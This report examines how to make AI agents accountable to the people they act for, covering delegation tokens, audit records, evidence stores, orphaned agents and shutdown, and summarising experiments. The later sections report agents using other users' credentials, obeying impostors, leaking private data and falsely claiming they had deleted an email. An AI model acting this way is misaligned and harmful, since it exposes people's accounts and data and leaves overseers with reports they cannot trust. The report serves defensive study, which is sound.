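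They considered three ways an attacker could defeat such a system: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one and attributing it to a trusted issuer, or attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections address the first attack, and digital signatures address the second. Addressing the third requires binding the ID to what the agent sends, much as content provenance standards bind a claim of origin to a photograph.

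The supplier could learn from this kind of ID that it was dealing with buyer 7, but not necessarily that Ana had allowed buyer 7 to order anything. Chan and colleagues thought it might be appropriate to include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings. They recommended limited experiments and said services should still admit agents without IDs.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing record of the authority a person grants to an agent. It lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has given it the necessary permission. The delegation credential combines the agent's identity and properties with information about the user, limits on the agent's authority, and signatures. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for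 signing in, so services could reuse much of what they already have.

The agent's properties matter because a service may otherwise overestimate what the agent can do. In one example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials and gives a diagnosis without watching a video assessment, because it can read only text. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked the doctor to review the video. South and colleagues also suggest keeping a person's roles apart by giving their work and private assistants separate credentials, so that a service can reject the use of work documents to fill in a private form.

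They propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules. Ana could write "buy our usual oils, nothing extravagant", and software would turn this into a list of products and a price limit. The list would be easy to audit, but someone would still have to check that it matched what she meant.

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a broader assessment, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, lead ed., 2025). The paper found that existing OAuth frameworks work well when an agent stays within one organisation and acts while its user is present, but may fall short when an agent crosses organisations, works alone for long periods or serves several people at once. No widely used protocol supported shared agents like the supplier correspondent.

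The paper also describes a gap in the middle of many chains. Agents often reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The agent identifies itself to an MCP server, which must then identify itself to the final service, often through custom code. If that code uses a general company account, the supplier sees neither Ana nor buyer 7, even though the first token contained both names. Agents that operate a web browser by clicking bypass token checks altogether.

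### Drafts for dealings between companies

Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) propose ways to extend the chain between organisations. None of these is a standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless it is replaced.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of the nested `act` field. The June draft defines six profiles for preserving and checking a delegation path through successive exchanges. Some reveal the whole path, while others reveal part of it or only the current actor. Harbour Foods could use partial disclosure to keep its internal agents private. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to describe an actor. The April draft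 proposes a common format and a way to identify each actor's entity type, which could help a supplier tell whether a person or an agent is placing an order.

Reece's August draft sets ten requirements that any solution should meet, including attenuation that the recipient can verify, a principal whose identity no intermediary can alter, and records that several companies can combine. It doesn't propose a mechanism for meeting them. The draft also addresses a problem that cryptography can't remove. Before the supplier can trust a signature from Harbour Foods, it has to establish that the key belongs to the real Harbour Foods. It has to do this once, when it first deals with the company, and can then rely on an unbroken history of keys.

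The most demanding requirement is for actions that a person must approve at the time. The approval must apply to one exact action and work only once, and a later agent in the chain must not be able to remove the need for it. A refused attempt must not use up the approval. Otherwise an attacker could submit an almost correct order, have it refused, and force Ana to approve the real one again.

Developers of two systems reported that their systems partly met this requirement. Both could tie an approval to an exact action, but neither carried the approval requirement through the chain of delegated authority. Reece suspects that existing token formats are the cause, since the two systems were built differently but had the same limitation. Reece also reports maintaining an implementation that covers all ten requirements, but leaves its details to later documents.

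### The Authority Protocol

Blackburn and colleagues propose checking each transaction against a company's current authority record. They are executives of ChainIT, which developed the Authority Protocol. In their design, a company keeps a versioned record of who may do what, and any grant to an agent refers to a particular version. The grant proves what someone authorised in the past, and a separate check establishes whether it still applies. Such a system would have held Reid and colleagues' procurement agent to the corrected $10,000 limit when it tried to close the deal.

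For order 1182, the protocol would work roughly as follows:

1. The buyer proposes the order but has no direct access to the account that pays for it.
2. The system computes a digest, a short code derived from the order's details. Changing the supplier's bank account or the amount produces a different digest.
3. It checks the buyer's identity and authority, the company's policy and the age of its information.
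4. It reserves €4,000 against the relevant limits, so no other order can use the same money.
5. If the order needs a person's approval, that person approves this exact digest.
6. The system issues a credential that is valid once, for this order only.
7. The software that sends the payment recomputes the digest, checks that it matches and uses up the credential.

Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the pooled limit with an agent that may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. When only $5,000 remains for the month, the agent submits two $4,000 payments at once. The system reserves money for one and rejects the other. But this monthly limit belongs to one agent's grant, so Ana would still need a shared limit for her three buyers.

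The agent later proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor. This exceeds its authority, so the finance director and a second person have to approve the exact payment. Their approval covers only this transaction and doesn't raise the agent's limit.

The design handles changing authority and simultaneous spending better than a plain OAuth token. It is also much more complicated. Payment networks don't generally accept its credentials, so a bank or payment company has to build the check into its own system. Blackburn and colleagues provide an architecture and worked scenarios but no measurements from a deployment. Small firms may reasonably decide that a shared budget and a bank account with a low limit give them most of the benefit.

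### Whose identity should an agent use?

All these designs give the agent its own identity. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite approach for scientific computing. Their system lets researchers use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. Each researcher signs in through their university, and every process in the session, including the agent, runs under the researcher's account. The scheduler that allocates computing time therefore handles the agent's jobs as the researcher's own.

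Thareja and colleagues call this accountability because a facility can attribute every job to a user and the agent gets no privileges that the user lacks. There is no shared account that would obscure who is responsible. The facility can also keep its existing software and rules. By default, agents may edit files in the researcher's project folders without asking, but submitting a computation always requires approval.

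They tested the arrangement on a reconstruction of the first black hole images. After two runs failed, an agent found that some required software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then ran successfully under the user's identity. This shows the mechanism works in practice, but the case studies did not test whether an investigator could later tell the researcher's actions from the agent's.

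Oswal and Cadeddu of Aurite AI, which develops controls for agents, say that giving an agent a human's credentials "destroys attribution exactly where it matters". South's 2025 paper also recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. Reece adds that if an agent acts with its principal's credentials, no record can prove that someone other than the agent gave approval.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "attribution" in two senses. Pegasus AI Studio makes principal attribution easy because the account leads directly to a researcher. Its critics worry about causal attribution, which requires distinguishing the researcher's actions from the agent's, and one agent's from another's. Studio also keeps data such as usage statistics for its chat assistant, but it records the text of prompts and the commands the assistant ran only if the user opts in. Without those records, an investigator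 might know that an agent was active but not which commands it ran.

The borrowed identity is defensible where the main question is whose computing allocation a job used. It is a poor choice for Harbour Foods, where Ana could be blamed for something the buyer did or blame the buyer for something she did. The company also needs to be able to stop one agent without locking Ana out of her account.

A delegation token can keep both kinds of attribution because it names the researcher as the subject and the agent as the actor. A computing facility could still charge the researcher's allocation while recording which agent submitted the job. In practice, the scheduler would also have to preserve the agent's name, and Thareja and colleagues deliberately left the existing scheduler unchanged.

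The designs can prove different things, even when all their checks succeed:

| Design | What it can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which instance is acting and who issued its ID | Who authorised the action, unless the ID includes this |
| OAuth delegation token | That the issuer named Ana as subject and buyer 7 as current actor | Whether the history of earlier agents is complete |
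| Delegation credential | That an AI agent has a specific person's permission | Whether the written permission matches the person's intention |
| Authority Protocol | That an exact transaction passed the current checks and had money reserved | Whether someone deceived the approver |
| Agent under the user's identity | Whose account and privileges the work used | Whether the person or the agent chose the action |

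### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on Ana's grant shows that it was signed with her key. If the company protects the key well, this is good evidence that she granted the authority, but weaker evidence that she understood it. She may have approved "orders up to €5,000" without realising that the buyer could place ten of them in a morning. Reece distinguishes what a system was supposed to show the approver, whether it appeared on a screen, and whether the approver understood it. A signature can establish the first and additional software may establish the second, but none of these designs can establish the third.

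A signature also can't show that the agent kept to the purpose of the grant. Blackburn and colleagues allow the digest to cover an invoice, which proves that nobody replaced the invoice after approval, but the invoice could still be fraudulent. They acknowledge that their protocol does not stop collusion, a deceived approver or malicious software inside a legitimate agent's environment. If the buyer orders oil for a friend of the warehouse clerk, every check may succeed because the amount, product and supplier are all permitted.

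An action may not have relied on the token, even if the token is correct. If the purchasing workspace also contains Ana's saved password, the buyer could use it for an order that the token doesn't cover. Reece therefore recommends that a checking system report only that the delegation it received was valid. If it can't rule out another route to the same resource, it should report that it can't determine whether the delegation governed the action.

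## Technical designs: tying workflows and workspaces to their owners

The token for order 1182 lasts ten minutes, but the restocking workflow began with the clerk's request at 9:50 and won't end until Harbour Foods pays the invoice. Anyone who has to explain the order needs a record that links these steps. They also need to know what the purchasing workspace contained that morning, because the buyer may have relied on something there that isn't recorded in any token.

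### Reconstructing a workflow

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a general vocabulary for such records. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or an order. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or software. A plan is a kind of entity that describes the steps an agent intended to take.

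This is enough to describe most of what an investigator would want to know about the order:

| What to record | For order 1182 | How PROV can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The clerk's request for olive oil | An entity that the ordering activity used |
| Plan | The restocking procedure and its version | A plan attached to the link between the buyer and the activity |
| Role | Buyer | A label on the same link |
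| Handoff | The correspondent's summary of the supplier's quote | An entity that one activity produced and another used |
| Approval | None, because the order is below €5,000 | A person's activity, which produces an approval |
| Tool call | The request that sent the order at 10:14 | An activity with its own start and end times |
| Result | The order itself | An entity that the ordering activity produced |

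The main links form a small graph:

```
            Harbour Foods Ltd
                    ^
                    | acted on behalf of
                   Ana <----------------------------+
                    ^                               |
                    | acted on behalf of            | acted on behalf of
                 buyer 7                     correspondent 2
                    ^                               ^
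                    | was associated with           | was associated with
            placing the order             summarising the quote
              ^           |                         ^
              |           | used                    | was generated by
              |           +-------------> summary of the quote
              | was generated by
          order 1182
```

The path straight up from order 1182 shows on whose authority it was placed, since the buyer acted for Ana and Ana acted for the company. The branch on the right helps trace the cause of an error. If the buyer ordered the wrong quantity, an investigator can compare the summary with the supplier's original quote to see whether the correspondent introduced the mistake.

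In PROV, "acted on behalf of" can apply to a single activity. This suits the correspondent, which may act for Ana in one email and for Ben in the next. But PROV doesn't require the chain to reach a person. A graph that stops at buyer 7 is valid, so Harbour Foods still needs the anchoring condition. PROV also has no built-in terms for spending limits. In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, Medda and Gong (2026) suggest using PROV's concepts to track where information came from, but don't expect it to express all of a system's policy rules.

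It is less clear how much of an agent's reasoning belongs in the graph. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) want provenance graphs and audit logs to cover everything from reasoning to action. Medda and Gong keep a model's private scratchpad out of the legal or clinical record. The narrower approach seems safer for assigning responsibility, because a model's stated reasons may not match what led to its action. The documents it read and the plan it submitted are better evidence, and an investigator can check them against other records.

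### From logging to auditing

A graph like this is fairly easy to build when one company holds all the records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses workflows that cross companies. In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Even if all three companies have good logs, the traveller can't tell which agent made the mistake.

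Logging records events, mostly for the people who run a system. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe auditing as a way for an outsider to establish afterwards what the user wanted, who delegated which authority, what permissions were in force and what happened, without having to trust the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes a similar distinction, and criticises policy engines that keep only the most recent caller in a chain of delegations. If a dispatch agent had sent order 1182, such an engine would have kept the dispatch agent's identity but lost the buyer's and Ana's.

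In the architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. A shared trace identifier travels with their requests so that an auditor can join the records later. The draft proposes four types:

- **Interaction records** cover prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals, such as the clerk's request.
- **Action records** describe a call to a tool or service at the point where it took effect.
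- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits. Nobody further along the chain may remove or reorder earlier entries.
- **Authorization transition records** capture each change in permission, including what triggered it and who made it.

In Reid and colleagues' procurement example, the last type would let an auditor find the corrected limit in force when the agent closed the deal. To show that the agent had not seen the correction, the auditor would also need a record of when the agent last checked the limit.

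For Harbour Foods, the draft's main weakness is its definition of a user, which covers both the party an agent acts for and the source of its instructions. The clerk asked for the oil, but Ana granted the authority to buy it. A record with a single "on behalf of" field could name either of them and be only partly right. The company should record the clerk as the source of the instruction and find Ana through the delegation to the buyer role.

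The draft's sample token shows how easily these parties can get mixed up. The text requires a human user to be the subject of every token in a run, but the sample puts the agent in the subject field and the user in a separate list. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names and encodings as placeholders, so this is probably easy to fix, but two companies that interpreted the field differently would have trouble joining their records.

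Better tracing also reveals more to trading partners. The supplier could use a continuous trace identifier to estimate the size of Harbour Foods' workflow and learn which agents took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at the company's boundary, or encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Neither measure helps if the supplier refuses to record what happened on its side, a problem the draft explicitly leaves unsolved.

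The document is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for a session about forming a working group to develop these ideas. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request's public history includes no reason.

AUDIT had a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allowed half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and then ten minutes for questions to the room. In an account of the meeting, Flanagan mentions the session but not its result, so AUDIT is best treated as a proposal that may or may not lead to a working group.

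### Who should keep the evidence

Brömme (2026) explains in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* why the people who run agents shouldn't have sole control of the evidence about them. An agent under investigation may be the component that reports its own actions. It might omit an event because somebody attacked it, its connection to the logger was faulty, or it made something up. If the team that runs the agent also controls the log, the signing keys and the audit, the team can hide its own mistakes, and an attacker who gets into its systems can alter everything at once.

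Brömme proposes that a company specify what each piece of evidence supports, by what mechanism, under which assumptions and against which threat. Suppose the managing director approves a €6,000 order. The system signs the approval and sends a digest of it to an outside timestamping service. The company can then show that the approval existed by the time of the timestamp and that nobody has altered it since. This evidence alone doesn't show that the director had the authority to approve the order. It also doesn't show exactly when the director approved it, because the company's own system supplied that time.

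To find missing records, which no signature can reveal, Brömme proposes measuring coverage as

C = M / N_expected

where N_expected is the number of events that should have produced a record and M is the number of those with at least one validated record. Suppose Harbour Foods' evidence store holds records of 48 orders for March. If the company takes the expected number from the buyer's own log, which also lists 48, C is 1. If it counts suppliers' order confirmations and finds 50, C is 0.96 and somebody needs to look for the other two. The formula is simple, but it is useful only if the expected number comes from a source that the agent doesn't control. Even then, a C of 1 can't rule out an event that nobody expected.

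At Harbour Foods, Ben's finance team could keep the evidence store while Ana's team runs the buyer. A smaller firm could give its outside accountant a read-only copy and keep the signing keys separate, close to what Brömme suggests for small teams. How independent the store needs to be depends on the dispute. Ben's store would help the managing director check Ana's account, but a supplier suing Harbour Foods has little reason to trust either Ben or Ana.

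Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an alternative in which each agent's operator runs a store and sends records to the other side's store during the transaction. They warn that this requires more trust in the operators than an independent store would. It could still work well for a dispute over olive oil, because Harbour Foods couldn't quietly change the copy the supplier already holds.

An AI agent that audits other agents also needs oversight. Brömme concedes that a faulty audit agent could produce a signed, timestamped finding that misrepresents the records, and recommends that people periodically check samples of its work. The model is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it in a working system.

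### A named owner for each decision

A company can have excellent evidence and learn from it that nobody was responsible for a task. Medda and Gong try to prevent this in home dementia care, where relatives, doctors, pharmacies and social services all need to act on the same information. In a US study they cite, 57% of respondents with fragmented care reported at least one coordination problem.

Their design lets agents interpret events and suggest actions, while a fixed set of rules decides what the agents may do. It assigns the underlying decisions to four kinds of owner:

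| Owner | What they decide or control | What the system must record |
|---|---|---|
| Designated human approver | Consequential actions within their remit | The scope and expiry of the approval, and the version of the care information it relied on |
| Service owner | Deadlines, escalation and accepting transferred tasks | Who owns each task, who is available and what remains unresolved |
| Model owner | Whether a model, prompt or retrieval change is fit for its permitted use | The version and the results of its validation |
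| Data steward | Data quality, access and retention | The source of the data and who accessed it |

Suppose a medication dispenser has no record of a scheduled dose. The agent can't conclude that the person missed it, because the dispenser may be faulty or the person may have taken the medicine elsewhere. If the care plan allows reminders, the agent may send one. It needs a named person's approval to start a professional review, and it has no tool for changing the medication.

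If a carer agrees to follow up, the system records the carer as the task's owner and sets a deadline. Medda and Gong treat this acceptance as separate from resolving the problem, and they hold the sender responsible for a transferred task until the receiver accepts it. At Harbour Foods, a disputed invoice would stay Ana's responsibility after her agent forwards it to finance, and would become Ben's only when he or someone on his team accepts it. This rule prevents the common failure in which each department believes the other is handling the problem.

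Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted cases, including a withdrawn consent, a failed service and a repeated alert. It behaved as required in all 18, while a simple event-response system passed two and a planner without memory passed one. They then removed parts of the design one at a time. Without the memory for unfinished work, it passed 12 cases and lost all six tasks it should have kept open. Without the rules that check permission, it passed 13 and made five forbidden tool calls.

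The comparison with the simpler systems shows little, because those systems could not keep tasks open or record outcomes. Medda and Gong also derived the test cases from the same requirements as the design, used simulated tools and fixed the planner's suggestions in advance. The tests that removed components are more informative because they show which component prevents which failure. None of these results establishes that a busy service would keep its list of owners current or that patients would benefit. Tracing a "designated approver" to a person also requires a rota that identifies who was on duty that night.

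### The workspace as a link of its own

Someone who can change a workspace can influence an agent's decisions without giving it an order. Suppose the buyer's standing instructions are in a shared folder, and a warehouse clerk adds an instruction to prefer a friend's company. The buyer then places orders in the right role, within Ana's limits and with a valid token. The chain leads to Ana, who may not know about the new instruction.

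An accountability chain therefore needs an inventory of the workspace that lists its memory and files, its accounts and credentials, the data and tools it can access, and the people who may change each of these. PROV can represent every version of the instructions as an entity with an author. If the record for order 1182 includes the version that the buyer used, an investigator can find the clerk's edit.

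Two of the designs above help with this. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design lets records include attestation, which is verifiable evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. Ana could use attestation to detect an unexpected change, but not to judge whether an expected configuration is wise. Medda and Gong's design suspends automation after a change to the model, rules, tools or memory structure until the relevant tests pass again. Suspending it for every edit to a supplier list would have been too slow, but it makes sense for changes to the buyer's tools or payment access.

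Sharing a workspace between principals causes further problems, even if each has a separate login. Suppose Ben asks the correspondent to offer one supplier early payment, and the correspondent saves a note about it. A month later, while working for Ana, it finds the note and makes the same offer. Ana lacks the authority to promise early payment, and Ben meant his instruction to apply only once. The log for the second email would correctly show that the correspondent was working for Ana, but that would lead the investigator to the wrong person.

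Medda and Gong's memory design offers a possible remedy. It stores past events, current permissions, unfinished tasks and completed outcomes separately, and treats free text as information, not instructions. Changes to consent, authorised contacts or the care plan must be authenticated and approved by a human. The system also rejects updates based on an outdated version. For Harbour Foods, each saved instruction should carry its author, purpose and expiry date, and the correspondent should see only those that apply to its current principal. Separate workspaces for Ana and Ben would be simpler and probably safer, but would mean maintaining some information twice.

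Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists owners and sponsors whom a company can ask about an agent. But to find out which notes the agent can read or who last edited its instructions, the company has to check the platform where the agent runs.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, gives each agent its own workspace, session history and directory for login details. Its documentation warns against sharing that directory between agents. However, the workspace is by default only the agent's starting folder, and the agent's tools can reach files elsewhere on the machine unless the user turns on sandboxing. The security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each installation and recommends separate installations for people who don't trust one another.

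OpenClaw's arrangement suits a person with a work assistant and a home assistant, since that person answers for both. At Harbour Foods, Ana and Ben would need isolated workspaces and a separate register of who owns them. Entra could supply much of the register, but the company would still have to record changes to each workspace and make sure an agent's registered identity matches the agent running there.

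### When the owner leaves

Suppose Ana leaves Harbour Foods on 10 April. Her delegation to the buyer runs until 31 May, so the buyer could keep placing orders for another 51 days on the authority of someone who no longer works there. Such an agent is an orphan. It may have a valid identity and a complete history, but nobody in the company currently answers for it.

Microsoft's tools can alert a sponsor's manager and co-sponsors when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves. An alert is useful, but under Medda and Gong's rule for handovers, it wouldn't make the recipient responsible for the agent. A sound transfer would have four steps:

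1. The company suspends Ana's roles or names a temporary owner, such as the managing director, who accepts them.
2. Ana's successor reviews the limits, the workspace and any unfinished tasks, then accepts or refuses each role.
3. The company issues new delegations from the successor. It cancels Ana's delegations, any tokens that depend on them and her access to the workspace.
4. The record keeps Ana as the owner of earlier orders and shows when each later owner took over.

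The second step matters because a successor can inherit a badly configured agent. If the buyer repeats an old mistake the day after the handover, it would be unfair to blame the successor for a setting that Ana chose and that a quick review could easily have missed. If the mistake happens again six months later, the successor has a much weaker excuse. The dates of acceptance and of the last configuration review would help a forum tell the two cases apart. Ana may still be willing to explain the old setting, but Harbour Foods can no longer discipline her, and it remains answerable to its suppliers.

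Expiry limits the damage if the company forgets to do any of this. If delegations lasted one month, an orphaned buyer could run for at most one month instead of the current three. But three roles would then need 36 renewals a year instead of 12, which risks the careless approvals that NIST warns about. A sensible compromise is shorter periods for roles that can spend money and longer ones for roles that only read.

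To find existing orphans, a company has to compare the owners of all running agents with its current staff list. The list of agents shouldn't come only from the identity register, which omits agents that nobody registered. The same problem arises with Brömme's expected number of records. The company's cloud bill may be a better starting point, although it won't include an agent on somebody's laptop. Beheshti and colleagues describe the wider management of agents as immature, with no established practices for tracking versions or controlling how agents change after a model update.

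### When a parent agent stops

Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them stops. Similarly, on Unix-like systems, a child process can continue after its parent exits, and the operating system assigns it a new parent. The new parent cleans up after the child when it exits, but has no record of the child's purpose.

In an example record from Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, an agent gives a sub-agent permission at 10:01 to send email until 10:30. If someone stops the first agent at 10:05, the sub-agent's permission still has 25 minutes left. The record identifies the first agent, so an investigator could trace the emails back to it, but nothing in the record makes the permission end when that agent stops.

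Recursive shutdown means stopping an agent together with every agent it started, every agent those agents started, and so on. The order of the steps matters. If Harbour Foods stops the parent first and then looks for its children, a child may have started another agent in the meantime. It is better to:

1. Block the whole branch from starting new agents or receiving new authority.
2. Follow the delegation records down to find every descendant.
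3. Revoke their permissions and stop them, while recording any unfinished work.
4. Compare the result with a separate list of running agents, in case a delegation record was missing.

Immediate shutdown can leave tasks unfinished. If Harbour Foods stops a dispatch agent after it sends the oil order but before it saves the supplier's confirmation, the replacement agent may send the order again. Medda and Gong attach a unique key to each action, so that the system can recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In this case, the supplier's system would have to check the key too. The unfinished task also needs an owner, who may be Ana or her successor, because the shutdown doesn't cancel a delivery already on its way.

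A shared sub-agent such as the correspondent shouldn't always stop when one of its parents stops, because it may still have work to do for Ben. But if the records are too muddled to separate his tasks from Ana's, stopping the whole agent is safer, even though Ben will have to start again.

Harbour Foods also can't shut down agents that other companies run. If the buyer has passed work to a logistics company's agent, Harbour Foods can withdraw the agent's authority to act for it and ask the company to stop the agent. It can't stop the agent directly or inspect what it is still doing, so it needs a contract that requires the logistics company to confirm the shutdown and hand over the records.

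## Experiments on agents: do they respect whose authority they hold?

An agent can hold a valid token from Ana and still act with someone else's login. The supplier correspondent works for Ana, Ben and the warehouse, so its memory may contain logins from all three. If it used Ben's login for one of Ana's tasks, the accounting system would record the action as Ben's, and an investigator would start with the wrong person.

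### Another user's password

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies this mistake in AppWorld, a simulation in which 99 fictional users have accounts on apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The agent serves one user at a time, but its long-term memory can include notes from sessions with other users. The mistake can happen without an attacker if the agent acts as a confused deputy.

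The study separates three events. Exposure means that another user's credential reaches the agent's prompt. Behaviour means that the agent acts in that user's account. A change of state means that the account is different afterwards. In AppWorld each event requires the one before it, so the probabilities multiply:

P(changed account) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change, given use)

An evaluation that measures only exposure treats the second factor as if it were 1.

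To measure exposure, So and colleagues put all 763 logins from the users' histories into one shared store and retrieved the five notes that best matched each task. Another user's credential appeared for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only giving each user a separate store removed the exposure.

Agents rarely used the logins they retrieved. When the notes described earlier sessions, DeepSeek Flash did not act in another user's account in any of 60 runs. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, it did so in 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

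The researchers then built a stress test to find out when exposure does lead to misuse. They took a memory containing the user's own credentials and replaced one of them with another user's working credential. The agent could still look up the right password elsewhere. Seven models each attempted the same 35 tasks, with the substitute credential worded in different ways:

| Wording in memory | Runs out of 35 that used the wrong person's account, lowest to highest model |
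|---|---|
| Record of a login, no owner named | 28 to 33 |
| Same record, owner's name in a tag at the end | 0 to 28 |
| Same tagged record, with a warning that some sessions were for other users | 0 to 23 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner named | 0 to 20 |
| Same note, naming the person the session was for | 0 to 1 |

With the first wording, the models also changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of the 35 runs. Most misuse in Gmail only involved reading, which the check for changed accounts can't detect, so those numbers understate the harm.

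The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the owner is named. Together with an earlier set of 30 tasks that two of the models attempted, they make up 305 pairs of runs. Naming the owner cut misuse from 92 runs to 1. Four of the seven models account for 91 of the 92, so the other three had almost no misuse to reduce.

In 35 tasks, So and colleagues used phone numbers as usernames to rule out the simpler explanation that the agents merely matched the owner's name to an email address in the login. DeepSeek and Sonnet still each misused the unnamed credential in 17 runs and the named one in none.

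A general instruction worked less well than a label. Telling agents to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the current user reduced misuse of the unlabelled record from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. Putting the owner's name at the start of the record reduced misuse to 4 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet. For the correspondent, a label on each password would probably prevent more misuse than another paragraph about respecting Ben's authority.

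The label has to be right, though. When the memory wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's account in 13 of 35 runs with the session notes and 32 with the records, and Sonnet did so in 19 and 30. Harbour Foods should therefore take the owner's name from the login session that created the note and not let the agent infer it later. Even correct owner labels in the notes led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when the memory held only the user's own credentials.

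These percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents misuse passwords, because the stress test removes the user's own credential from memory and offers only one replacement, in some versions worded as the user's own record. When the researchers put the user's credential back beside the unlabelled record, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet. They also tried a customer service simulation that requires authentication before the agent acts. Another customer's record appeared in 86 of 115 tasks, but agents entered other customers' accounts no more often than they did without memory.

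Estimating prevalence would require knowing how often real memories resemble the stress test. One of the test's conditions may be fairly common in shared stores. For 79.5% of the required apps, every note the search returned belonged to somebody else. The researchers also chose their main comparison after collecting most of the data, although they had fixed the 35 tasks and the wordings beforehand. This choice is unlikely to explain the result, given the size of the effect and the later controls.

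The experiment also exposes a weakness in ordinary testing. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's account. In one of them, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and had them sent to that user's address. It would pass a test that checked only whether it had bought the earbuds, and the victim would appear as the customer in a shop's log.

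### Requests from people who aren't the owner

So and colleagues' agents had one legitimate user and a misleading memory. *Agents of Chaos* describes a messier setting, in which many people could write to the same agent. Six agents, each with a human owner and its own virtual machine, ran on OpenClaw for two weeks. They had email, a chat service, lasting memory and no restrictions on their tools. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, and many tried to make them fail.

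The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look harmful, even when the task did nothing for the owner. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal its owner's Social Security number but later disclosed it, along with bank details. One agent recognised someone posing as its owner but accepted the same impostor in a separate conversation. It then deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

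Agents also refused some requests, including to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails or pass malicious messages to other agents. One warned another that a researcher's requests looked manipulative, and the second became more cautious. An owner's instruction could also override a researcher's. A researcher had pressed one agent into agreeing to leave a chat server, but when its owner told it to stay, it complied immediately.

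These cases suggest that the agents took ownership into account but couldn't reliably tell who the owner was. The paper attributes this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, whom its actions affect and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. This explanation fits the cases, but the study didn't test it against alternatives, such as poor access controls.

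The agents' reports were also unreliable. One said it had deleted a confidential email that was still in the mailbox. If the buyer reports that it has cancelled order 1182, Ana should check with the supplier.

The researchers set out to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough, so the study can't give a failure rate. They didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The software was also an early version with many faults. A company could rule out some of these outcomes by giving its agents fewer tools, but the case studies can't show how many would remain.

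### Finding the agent at fault

After something goes wrong, an investigator has to find the agent and the step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, which tests whether a language model can do this from the log. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and human experts labelled each failure with the agent and step responsible.

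Who&When defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, it selects the earliest. For the forty cases of oil, both the correspondent's loose summary and the buyer's failure to question the quantity could qualify, since fixing either would have prevented the mistake. Who&When would attribute the failure to the correspondent because its error came first. That is a reasonable convention for debugging, but it doesn't establish that the correspondent's error was more serious.

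Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a model as the investigator, mainly with GPT-4o. Averaged over the two kinds of system in the benchmark, with and without the correct answer to the original task, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Divide the log in half repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |
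| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, therefore come from different methods. The method that was best at finding the agent did worse than guessing at finding the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

People found the task hard as well. The three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. They settled the uncertain labels by discussion, so some of the "correct" answers are judgements the experts agreed on after talking them through.

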